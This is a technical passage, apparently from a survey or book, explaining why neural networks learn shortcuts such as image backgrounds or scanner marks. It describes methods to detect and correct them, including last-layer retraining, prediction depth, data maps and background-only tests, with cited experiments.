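The shortcut gives the conflict examples a margin of −1. Suppose there are 10 of them among 1,000 examples, and 900 noise features with a typical size of 1. Each conflict example has its own pattern of noise, so the model can raise that example's margin from −1 to 1 by adding 2/900 of the pattern to its weights. This adds about 4/900 to the sum of squares for each example, or 0.044 for all ten. Using the shortcut and the noise together brings the sum to about 0.054, compared with 1 for the intended feature alone. The actual sum is somewhat higher than 0.054, because the added weights also disturb the margins of other examples, but it remains well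 below 1.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this. If fewer than a tenth of the training examples are conflict examples, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise features for each conflict example, then the max-margin solution almost certainly relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. Such a model does no better than chance on new conflict examples, because their noise differs from the noise in the training examples. This can happen even when a model has fewer weights than training examples. The model in the experiment had 300 weights and 1,000 examples, so an engineer would have had little reason to expect memorisation.

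This differs from the bird example, where the combined rule lowered the expected loss because some birds were hard to recognise. Here the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, so the best possible rule for the training distribution ignores the shortcut. This explanation also fits the fully trained Waterbirds network, which seems to have memorised its few conflict images.

To discourage shortcuts, Puli and colleagues stop the margins from growing without limit. A model that uses only the perfect intended feature has the same margin on every example, whereas one that uses the shortcut has smaller margins on the conflict examples than on the rest. They prove that in their linear setting, with fewer features than examples, a model with exactly equal margins on all training examples must ignore both the shortcut and the noise. They therefore tried several losses that penalise margins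 above a certain size. A neural network trained on the artificial data scored below chance on the test with ordinary cross-entropy and 100% with these losses.

### One feature can starve another

In the two-feature model, the shortcut slowed learning of the intended feature by making most images easy to classify. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* named this effect "gradient starvation" in 2018. Its example was a class in which one feature appears in every image and another in only some. The network learns the common feature first, and then learns little about the rarer one from images that contain both.

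Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) show in *Gradient Starvation* that a small change in the training data can make a network take a shortcut. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and drew a curved boundary between them. When they moved the groups apart just enough for a straight line to fit between them, the network used almost only the horizontal axis. Its boundary passed very close to some of the points, although its training loss was nearly zero. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual measures against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

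In their formal definition, feature A starves feature B if making A stronger in the data reduces the trained network's response to B. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same training examples contain both. The proof assumes two classes and an extremely wide network whose output changes almost linearly with its weights. They also ran experiments on ordinary networks, where these assumptions don't hold.

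Starvation can help when the dominant feature is also the reliable one, because ignoring weaker features keeps the network from learning accidental details. For cases where the dominant feature is unreliable, Pezeshki and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the network's scores, which helps the network learn more features. Puli and colleagues later included the same penalty among their losses because it also keeps margins from growing.

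### Which cue do networks choose when all are equally good?

The size of a feature is easy to define in a small model but not in a photograph, so many researchers talk about simplicity instead. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to rely on simple features and ignore complex ones that predict the label just as well.

Shah and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2020, using images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. In the training images, both halves predicted the label perfectly. When the halves disagreed in the test images, the networks classified them by the digit. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the experiment and found the same, with accuracy falling to 0% in the groups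 where the halves disagreed.

With only two cues, it's hard to say why the network relied on one of them. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared more cues in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained networks on images of simple coloured shapes on a black background, in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each perfectly predicted the label. For example, every image in one class might show a small red square at the same angle. They then tested the networks on all the other combinations of these cues. If a network gives a small blue triangle the label that went with blue in training, it is using colour.

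The researchers trained three kinds of network (a fully connected one, a convolutional one and a vision transformer), each from ten random starting points. All three relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer classified by colour nearly every time and did no better than chance on the other cues. The convolutional network also made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers made colour useless, the networks relied on scale instead.

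The researchers repeated the test with photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though the preference was weaker than in the original test. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on images like the training images, so the networks were probably also using something the researchers had not labelled.

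These networks could learn the other cues, and did learn shape, for instance, when only shape predicted the label. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks favour colour because far more settings of the weights produce a colour rule than a shape rule, so training is more likely to arrive at a colour rule. They link this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a rule. "Answer 1 if it is red" has a shorter description than a rule for recognising triangles at any size and angle. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they used estimates, which agreed with the order in which the networks favoured the cues.

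The experiment shows that a bad dataset isn't the only cause of shortcuts. The data didn't favour colour, but networks with different designs and starting points still relied on it. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that a network is equally likely to learn any of several equally good rules, at least when one cue is much simpler. If the intended feature is the complex one, the chance that a network has learned it may be low before anyone looks at the training curve.

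### Two theories from 2026

Most of these explanations come from linear models or experiments. Two papers from 2026 propose a fuller mathematical account, each under strong assumptions.

Lim and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. For a very wide network the kernel stays almost fixed during training. It can then be split into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If training minimises the squared error, the share of a pattern that the network still has to learn after time *t* is

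e^(−η × λ × t)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore learned much sooner. By the time a network has learned 99% of one pattern, it has learned only about 37% of another with an eigenvalue a tenth as large.

Lim and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network when the images form clusters, most of them in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. They find that the large clusters produce the large eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. They also find that the shortcut keeps more influence after training has finished, whereas in the two-feature model the intended feature is only delayed. This lasting influence depends on how much the images within a cluster vary. When the clusters' centres are at right angles and at a distance of 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share *π* of the images gets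 a final weight of *π*/(*v* + *π*), where *v* is the variance within clusters.

Suppose one cluster has 47.5% of the images and another has 2.5%. If *v* is 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of about 13 to 1. If *v* is only 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, which are nearly equal. So variation among the images and a small number of conflict images are enough for the shortcut to dominate, even if the network doesn't memorise the conflict images through noise.

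Lim and colleagues therefore disagree with part of Puli and colleagues' account. They prove that with a very strong penalty on the scores, a linear network learns the same decision boundary as one trained on squared error, and that boundary still leans towards the shortcut, so margins can't be the only cause. The two results are compatible because Puli and colleagues assume an intended feature that is identical in every image of a class, which makes exactly equal margins possible. Birds in real photographs vary, so a penalty on margins will probably help less there than in Puli and colleagues' linear model.

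Lim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and the photographs of celebrities. Labels based on the shortcut matched the patterns with large eigenvalues better than the true labels did. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions. They also acknowledge that patterns with large eigenvalues don't always have a large influence after training, since the length of a cluster's average image affects eigenvalues and influence differently.

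*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a nonlinear network and an intended feature that is harder to find. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a small share of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

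When a two-layer network goes through ordinary training on fresh examples, both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start because the network can read it from a single number. Soon the network's answers depend entirely on the shortcut. The network then has large margins on most examples and learns little from them, which slows the shortcut's growth and almost stops the growth of the intended feature. This is starvation again, but the analysis does not treat the network as linear.

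They prove that as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on conflict examples. This happens even though the network sees enough examples that it could learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of conflict examples to shrink towards zero as *d* grows, and it covers only a limited training time. So it describes cases like the COVID-19 X-rays, where the source predicted every label, better than it describes Waterbirds.

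Their result also matters for methods for finding conflict images among a network's early mistakes, since these methods rely on the network learning the shortcut first.

### A feature can be represented without being used

So far, "learning a feature" has meant two things. A network represents a feature if its internal activations contain information about it, which researchers can check by training a probe on those activations. It uses the feature if changing the feature would change its answer. A network can represent the bird in a picture and still base its answer on the background.

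Most of the layers in an image classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, often a couple of thousand. The last layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to get a score for each label. If some of the numbers describe the bird and others describe the background, the weights determine how much each counts. A network could therefore take a shortcut because its last layer gives the background too much weight, even though the earlier layers have learned everything they should.

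Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on their own versions of Waterbirds. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on bird pictures in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Then they tested it on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Background matches bird in training | Test: ordinary pictures | Test: birds on grey |
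|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any conflict images did worse than chance on its worst group. But with the background removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had the information it needed to recognise the birds, but a misleading background outweighed that information.

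### Retraining only the last layer

If the weighting is the problem, it should be fixable without changing the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of images, with equal numbers from each of the four groups, and left all the other weights unchanged. They call this deep feature reweighting, and it takes very little computing time.

On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which trains the whole network on the worst group's loss. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because it gives most weight to pictures where the background helps.

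The method also worked on other data, though not equally well. On the blond-hair task, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. On a language task where words such as "no" and "never" act as a shortcut, it rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

The network may have learned about birds from ImageNet rather than from the bird pictures. If so, the experiment would show that further training preserves old knowledge, but not that a network learns the intended feature while a shortcut is available. The two-part pictures help address this concern because Kirichenko and colleagues trained those networks from scratch. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new classifier trained on the network's activations identified what the bottom half of the picture showed with high accuracy, even for cars and trucks.

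When the digit matched every time, the outcome depended on how hard the bottom half was. The new classifier could still recover another digit or a piece of clothing well, even though the network itself scored 0% on the groups where the halves disagreed, but it could not do the same for cars and trucks. So the networks had usually represented the bottom half, even when they didn't use it. Shah and colleagues' results didn't rule this out, because they had measured only which half the networks used, in images where the digit always matched.

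The results for texture are less encouraging. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, 21.4% of the answers from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet matched the shape. Retraining only its last layer on the repainted images raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Most of the preference for texture must therefore come from the earlier layers.

The same comparison includes a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it follows shape in only 20.5% of its answers, about the same as a network with ordinary training. It does better on several other tests, so it may well have learned more about shape, but the final training on ordinary images seems to have taught its last layer to rely on texture again.

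### How much do the earlier layers lose?

Retraining the last layer shows that some information about the intended feature has survived, but not how much was lost. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured this layer by layer. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies side by side, one on clean data, where the shortcut was useless, and the other on data where it nearly always predicted the label. The copies shared some blocks, which let the researchers test what would happen if, for instance, only the last layer had learned from clean data.

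They did this for four network designs on three datasets, including Waterbirds. No single block was responsible for the shortcut. The blocks before the last layer picked up the shortcut, and simple cues such as a watermark appeared earlier than a person's gender did. The intended feature was lost mostly in the deep layers.

The deepest layer in this study is the last layer itself, so this finding doesn't count against last-layer retraining. When the shortcut was most reliable, training the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors. Most of what Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting is therefore the wrong weighting that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, and the two studies largely agree.

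Studies differ on how much of the intended feature a network retains after it learns a shortcut. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after training on clean data and 18.2% after training with the shortcut. Retraining the last layer on clean data removed about two thirds of the difference, which left an error of roughly 7%, more than three times that of the clean network. The earlier layers, especially the block just before the last layer, had therefore lost some information about the birds. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they had less to learn about birds than a network trained from scratch would.

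LaBonte and Muthukumar's model suggests when the loss will be worse. Their proof of suppression requires conflict examples to become vanishingly rare. When they kept the share of conflict examples fixed and large enough in simulations, the shortcut grew too strong for the data and began to shrink. The intended feature could then grow. The network never fully forgot the shortcut, and ended up with separate groups of units for the XOR rule and the shortcut. Retraining the last layer should work in this situation, because the new layer can give more weight to the XOR units.

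They also calculate how fast the intended feature recovers in a simplified version with a single unit. If λ is now the share of conflict examples, the growth rate is

2 × λ × (1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This gives 0.28 when 5% of the examples are conflict examples, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. The intended feature therefore grows about twenty times more slowly at 0.1% than at 5%. The formula ignores most of what happens in a real network, and LaBonte and Muthukumar present this part as preliminary. But it agrees with the results on the car and truck pictures, where a new classifier could recover the difficult half once only 1% of the training images were conflict images.

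Like the worst-group loss, retraining the last layer depends on someone knowing the shortcut, but it needs background labels for only a small set of images. For a hospital's X-rays, someone would first have to suspect the scanner or the marker, then find enough patients for whom it suggests the wrong diagnosis.

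## Can the course of training reveal a shortcut?

A validation curve averages over many images and reflects only how well the network's outputs match the labels. Engineers can also save the loss on each image after every epoch, the activations in every layer, the size of each weight update, and the network's confidence. Networks often learn a shortcut before the intended feature, so these records might show signs of the shortcut that the average hides. The equal-loss argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the average loss.

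### Separate curves for agreeing and conflict images

One option is to plot the loss separately for images where the shortcut agrees with the label and for conflict images. In the two-feature model, for example, the loss on every image is 0.69 before training. By step 50 the average loss has fallen to 0.14, but the loss on conflict images has risen to about 1.8 and doesn't return to 0.69 until about step 230. The average keeps falling because only 5% of the images are conflict images.

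In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in neural networks. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, and trained a network to name the digit. The loss on the matching images quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on the other 1% rose at first, and began to fall only after the loss on the matching images was nearly zero. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the network was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation.

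In a reversed version of the task, the network had to name the colour, and the digit was the spurious cue. The correlation was just as strong, but the network scored 99.97% on the balanced test and the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. A gap between the curves is therefore a sign that the network relies on the correlated feature, not just that the data contain a correlation.

The gap between the groups can later close on training images, as it did for the fully trained Waterbirds network. An engineer who plotted the groups separately from the start would have seen a problem that the final values no longer showed.

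Drawing these curves still requires labels for a feature that someone already suspects.

### Looking for conflict images among early mistakes

If a network fits agreeing images first, the images it gets wrong early in training are likely to be conflict images. Several methods use these early errors to find conflict images without labels for the shortcut.

"Learning from Failure" is also the name of a method, which trains two networks side by side. The first should learn the shortcut as thoroughly as possible. Its loss on an image is

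(1 − p^q) / q

where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Under this loss, an image pulls on the weights p^q times as hard as it would under cross-entropy. If *q* is 0.5, an image with a *p* of 0.81 keeps 90% of its pull, while an image with a *p* of 0.04 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on the images it already finds easy, which early in training are mostly those where the shortcut works.

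The second network uses cross-entropy but gives each image a weight:

weight = first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

Both losses in this formula are cross-entropies. On an agreeing image, the first network might have a loss of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.02. On a conflict image, losses of 3 and 0.5 would give a weight of 0.86. So the second network learns mainly from images that the first one can't fit.

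With the coloured digits, this raised accuracy on the balanced test from 50.3% to 74.0%. On the blond-hair task, accuracy on conflict images rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. The first network had to be deliberately biased. When Nam and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network, the method scored 49.9% on the digits, no better than ordinary training. An ordinary network also learns something about the digits, so its mistakes are a less reliable guide to which images conflict.

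In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler method. They train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and list the training images it gets wrong. Then they train a new network on the same data, with each listed image repeated many times. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for the method that needs a background label for every training image.

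Liu and colleagues also used the background labels to check what was on the list, which contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). The shares below follow from the percentages they report.

| Group | Share of training images | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% |

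The list has only about 260 of the 4,795 training images, and almost half of them are conflict images, compared with 5% in the full set. Someone looking through it would have a good chance of noticing the backgrounds. But more than half of the listed images show waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. So early mistakes don't always come from a conflict with the shortcut. They can also come from wrong labels, because networks tend to fit mislabelled images late.

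The list of early mistakes was much less useful for a language task where words such as "no" act as a shortcut. The worst group made up 2.2% of the list, compared with 1.0% of the training data.

A third method, SPARE, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, sorts the images of each class into clusters early in training according to the network's outputs, without waiting for the network to make mistakes. If the network has already learned a shortcut, the images that share it should form a large cluster and the conflict images a small one. SPARE then draws more training examples from the small clusters.

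Timing matters for all of these methods. In the Waterbirds experiment, the list worked best when the first network had trained for 40 to 60 epochs. A network that trains for too long fits every image, so there are no errors left to list. Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs and other settings by checking worst-group accuracy on validation images with labelled backgrounds. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. For "Learning from Failure", it fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. Both of these lower figures are below the 72.6% that ordinary training reached with well-chosen settings.

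The methods can work against a known shortcut with few labels. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9%. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to know which correlation to look for. The methods also need conflict images in the training data. The COVID-19 collection had none, so a list of early mistakes could not have included any.

### Prediction depth

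Another approach measures how many layers a network needs to classify an image. Early layers tend to pick up simple features and later layers more complicated ones. If a 121-layer network can already classify an X-ray after the fourth layer, it is probably using simple features.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used a measure called prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues had introduced in 2021. It works as follows:

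1. Run a sample of training images through the network and save their activations at every layer.
2. Run the image of interest through the network. At each layer, find the 29 saved images with the most similar activations, and let their labels vote.
3. Find the earliest layer from which the vote stays the same all the way to the last layer. That layer is the image's prediction depth.

For example, if the votes at six successive layers are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, the prediction depth is 4. If the vote is nearly tied in any of the last three layers, the depth is undefined, which is common early in training.

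Murali and colleagues first tested whether depth predicts which of two cues a network will use. They made two-part pictures with an item of clothing, the intended feature, in the bottom half and something else that always matched the label in the top half. On its own, the clothing had an average depth of 3.9. When the top half showed a plane or a car (average depth 6.8), the network relied on the clothing and was still right 99.0% of the time after the researchers blanked out the top half. When the top half showed a handwritten digit (average depth 2.2), accuracy without it fell to 50.8%, about chance. The network that had learned the digit instead of the clothing had the higher validation accuracy, 99.95% compared with 99.1%.

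They then plotted the number of images at each depth and looked for peaks in the early layers. Early layers settle quickly in training, so a peak there should appear soon. In these experiments, it was visible within two epochs.

Three of the tests used chest X-rays and DenseNet-121, the network design in several of the earlier medical studies. The first reproduced the COVID-19 dataset of DeGrave and colleagues, in which positive and negative images came from different sources. In the second, most images of pneumonia came from one collection and most healthy ones from another. Both plots had a very high peak in layers 1 to 4. Doctors find these diseases hard to see on an X-ray, so it is suspicious that a few layers were enough to classify the images. Saliency maps for the fourth layer also highlighted regions outside the lungs.

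The third test used the NIH images of pneumothorax, where chest drains can serve as a shortcut. The plot was less lopsided, with peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two appeared after one epoch and hardly changed, while the third grew as the network learned the harder images. The saliency maps for the early peaks highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. The trained network had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without, close to the 0.94 and 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. The accuracy and AUC curves from the same run gave no sign of the drains.

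Murali and colleagues also compared two versions of this dataset that had the same healthy patients. The average depth was 53 when every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75 when none did. The sick patients in the two versions may have differed in other ways, but a lower depth with drains is what one would expect if drains make the task easier.

These results are encouraging for a measure that needs no labels for the shortcut. However, the researchers chose datasets where they already knew of a shortcut, and they judged the peaks by eye. The results therefore don't show how often a network that had learned the intended features would produce similar peaks.

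### An easy feature can be the right one

An early peak shows that a task is easy for the network, which doesn't always mean the network has learned a shortcut. Handwritten digits have an average depth of only 2.2, and a network that reads them with its first few layers is doing what its designers want. In the coloured-digit experiment, the network that named colours correctly was also using the easier feature. An engineer needs outside knowledge of how hard the task should be to treat an early peak as a warning.

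For chest X-rays, that knowledge comes from doctors, but what is hard for people is not always hard for networks. In a test by Liu and He, a network was far better than researchers in the field at identifying which collection a photograph came from. This was the intended task, so the network was not using a shortcut. A network might likewise easily detect a real sign of disease that radiologists miss.

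Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if the task becomes harder for the network when the feature no longer correlates with the label. Testing for this means comparing training plots for the same task with and without the shortcut. The researchers could do this for the drains because they knew about them, but an engineer with an unfamiliar dataset has only the plot for the data as given.

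By the same definition, a feature can be harmful to one network and harmless to another. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch that appears in the left corner of even digits and the right corner of odd ones. A fully connected network learns to use the patch's position, but a network designed to ignore position can't.

Not every shortcut produces a peak in the first few layers. The researchers also tried a measure of difficulty that needs less compute, based on how uncertain a group of very small networks was about each image. It picked up simple marks on the NIH X-rays but missed the drains. A small network of this kind, trained specifically to detect drains, reached an AUC of only 0.58. If a shortcut is about as complicated as the intended feature, the two may not differ in difficulty.

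Fast learning alone is even weaker evidence of a shortcut. In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) put a magenta patch on the images of two of four classes. Networks already trained on other classes generally reached moderate accuracy on the patched images sooner than a network trained from scratch. They probably learned faster because of what they already knew rather than by exploiting the patch, since covering it improved their accuracy. The experiment was small, and the paper's text and results are inconsistent about which networks had the higher final accuracy.

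### Data maps

A data map shows how a network's answer to each image changed during training. It plots each image by the average probability that the network gave to the correct label across all epochs and by how much that probability varied. Images that the network learns early and keeps getting right have a high average and little variation.

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) drew such maps for test images in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, a study of whether more varied data make better medical networks. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect pneumothorax on X-rays from a Spanish hospital that had used two scanners, one made by Philips and the other by Imaging Dynamics. The training images were split almost evenly between the scanners, but 270 of the 306 positive images came from the Philips scanner.

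Three images, all from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, stood out on the map of positive test images because the network had given them a low probability of being positive throughout training. When the researchers trained only on Philips images, those three no longer stood out, even though the network had never seen an image from their scanner. This suggests training on both scanners had taught the network to treat Imaging Dynamics images as healthy.

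Only three positive test images came from that scanner. All three were of men, but sex is an unlikely explanation because the images looked much the same on the map when the training set contained only men. Sourget and colleagues also saw a clear separation between the scanners among the negative images, which were far more numerous.

The AUCs in the same study give stronger support. The network trained on both scanners had an AUC of 0.796 on all the test images, but only 0.636 on Philips images and 0.525 on Imaging Dynamics images. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern with two hospitals. A network that ranked every Philips image above every Imaging Dynamics image, and matched the two-scanner network's AUC within each scanner, would have an overall AUC of about 0.80. Reliance on the scanner is therefore enough to explain the higher overall score.

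The researchers could recognise the pattern on the map only because the hospital had recorded the scanner for each image. Without that record, they would have seen three unexplained outliers. A data map still requires less prior knowledge than separate curves, because it shows which images need an explanation before anyone suspects a particular cause.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

These methods look for a shortcut that a network is already learning. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tested whether training records can predict a failure before it happens.

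Monin trained many copies of a very small convolutional network, with different random seeds, to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In the training images, a coloured pixel in the corner always matched the label. After every step, he measured accuracy on images with the pixel and on images without it. In many runs the two accuracies rose together for a long time before they separated. He counted a failure from the first step where the gap exceeded five percentage points and then stayed above that level for nearly all of the next 90 steps.

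He then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether a failure would begin within the next 200 steps. Its inputs were based on nine quantities from ordinary training and did not include the accuracy on clean images. Among the nine were the loss, the size of the weights, the network's confidence and the entropy of its outputs, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the labels. For each quantity, the model used the current value and the average, variation and slope over the last 100 steps.

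Half of the test cases came shortly before a failure and half came earlier, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Monin also applied the model, without retraining it, to a small fully connected network.

| Inputs to the prediction | New runs of the convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities | 74% | 58% |
| Weights and gradients only | 65% | 38% |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 65% |
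| Number of training steps only | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows that the model learned more than the stage at which failures tend to happen. It was still right 71% of the time with loss and accuracy removed from the nine quantities, although confidence and entropy carry some of the same information. In runs that never failed, a version that used only current values gave a false warning 75% of the time, while the full model, which also used recent history, did so 3% of the time.

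The full model transferred poorly to the other network, and the version based on weights and gradients did worse than guessing. This makes sense because the typical size of a weight or gradient depends on the network's design. The version that used only confidence and entropy, which mean the same thing in any classifier, did about equally well on both networks.

If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of case, an accuracy of 74% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3. This is modest evidence, but it is stronger than an average curve that fits both rules equally well, which gives a ratio of 1.

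Monin used a very controlled setting, where the shortcut was a single pixel that always matched the label, and doesn't claim that the result holds for larger networks or other shortcuts. He left out runs that failed too early to have enough steps before the failure. Every fully connected run in the test eventually failed, so the test can't show how often the model would give false warnings for that design. The model also had to learn from runs where someone knew the shortcut and had clean images to test for it. An engineer dealing with an unknown shortcut would have to hope that its warning signs resemble those in the training runs.

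In these runs, accuracy on clean images kept up with accuracy on images with the pixel until late in training, so the network must have been using the digits until then. It apparently learned the intended feature first and came to depend on the shortcut later. A method that searches for shortcuts only at the start of training could miss one like this. Monin also cites a 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues, who found that the two kinds of learning don't always happen in separate stages.

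### What can change while the curve is flat

A network can also change a lot after its training curve levels off, as the two-feature model did while the intended feature caught up with the shortcut.

The best-known example in real networks is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic such as addition that wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later, with training accuracy still perfect, accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%.

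Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of a network trained on this kind of addition to find out how it had learned. The network first memorised the training examples. Then, while its training accuracy was perfect and its performance on new examples was still poor, it gradually built a general method that represents numbers as waves and adds them using trigonometry. Its performance on new examples improved sharply only when it also lost the memorised answers. The apparent jump was therefore the end of a gradual process that neither accuracy curve showed.

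Grokking shows that a network can keep changing how it reaches its answers while its training curve is flat. Nanda and colleagues could track this change only with measures they designed after working out the network's method. Grokking differs from shortcut learning, though, because memorised answers fail even an i.i.d. test and the hidden change was an improvement. The networks were also tiny and trained on artificial tasks, and the effect depends on conditions such as a penalty on large weights.

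## What do tests that remove or alter parts of an image show?

Researchers can also change a network's images and see how its answers change. In a background-only test, they cut from each image a piece that should not show the intended feature. They train a new network on these pieces and test it on pieces from other images. If its accuracy beats the majority-class rate, the pieces must contain something that correlates with the label.

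A masking test covers part of the image, either the region that matters or everything else. In an editing test, researchers change one feature, keep the rest the same, and compare the network's outputs before and after. For example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays, and Xiao and colleagues exchanged the backgrounds of photographs. The networks in both studies had learned from whole images, so a change in their outputs was evidence about which features they used.

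A background-only test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a network trained on the full images uses it, because the test involves a different network. For example, the copyright tags on the horse pictures were available to both classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, but only the older one relied on them.

### Classifying blank corners

In 2008, the computer scientist Lior Shamir found that a program could identify people in common face collections from a patch of background with no face or hair in it. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, extended this background-only test to nine collections of objects and scenes. They cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from the centre of each image. Their classifier was a program that calculates 2,885 measurements of texture, edges and other properties, not a neural network. Every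 class had the same number of test images, so the majority-class rate was the same as the rate from random guessing.

| Collection | Guessing | Accuracy on squares |
|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | 1% | 70.6% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 81.1% |
| NEC Animals | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Caltech 101 | 1% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet (689 classes) | 0.15% | 0.69% |
| PASCAL | 5.3% | 7.6% |

The high scores for the two COIL collections provide little evidence about backgrounds, because the backgrounds had already been removed from those pictures and a square from the centre shows part of the object. NEC Animals is a better test because its pictures have a standard background. Squares from the bottom right corner contained no part of the object and looked alike to a person, but the program still identified 33.7% of them, and 45.5% when the squares were 200 by 200 pixels.

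Model and Shamir tested whether the squares contained a real sign of the object that people can't see. They trained the program to separate cars from animals using squares from one collection, then tested it on squares from another. A real sign of a car should work in both. Accuracy was between 62.7% and 72.6% within a collection but between 48.4% and 52.1% across collections, where guessing gives 50%. The program had therefore learned differences specific to each collection's pictures of cars and animals, not differences between cars and animals in general.

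The problem also occurs with audio. Model and Shamir cite a study in which a program classified speakers' accents very accurately from one second of silence at the start of each recording.

Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy of deep convolutional neural networks*, repeated the test with convolutional networks and included medical images. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) report some of the results in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*. In one collection of faces, a network given only a corner of each picture named the right person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% by guessing. In Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Dhar and Shamir recommend running such control experiments before trusting a network's score.

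### Images with no blank corner

Many images have no blank part. If a slide is full of tissue, a network that classifies it from one corner may be using the tissue. To test whole images instead, Erukude and colleagues put every image through a mathematical transformation, trained a network on the transformed images, and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on the originals.

Erukude and colleagues tried three transformations. A Fourier transform describes the whole image as a sum of waves. A wavelet transform separates coarse structure from fine detail and records where each detail is. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it, which removes fine noise but keeps edges. They reasoned that these changes should make visible objects harder to recognise, but might preserve or strengthen faint traces of how the camera took the picture. If accuracy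 stays the same or rises, they treat that as a warning.

| Collection | Original | Fourier | Wavelet | Median filter | Median filter, then wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
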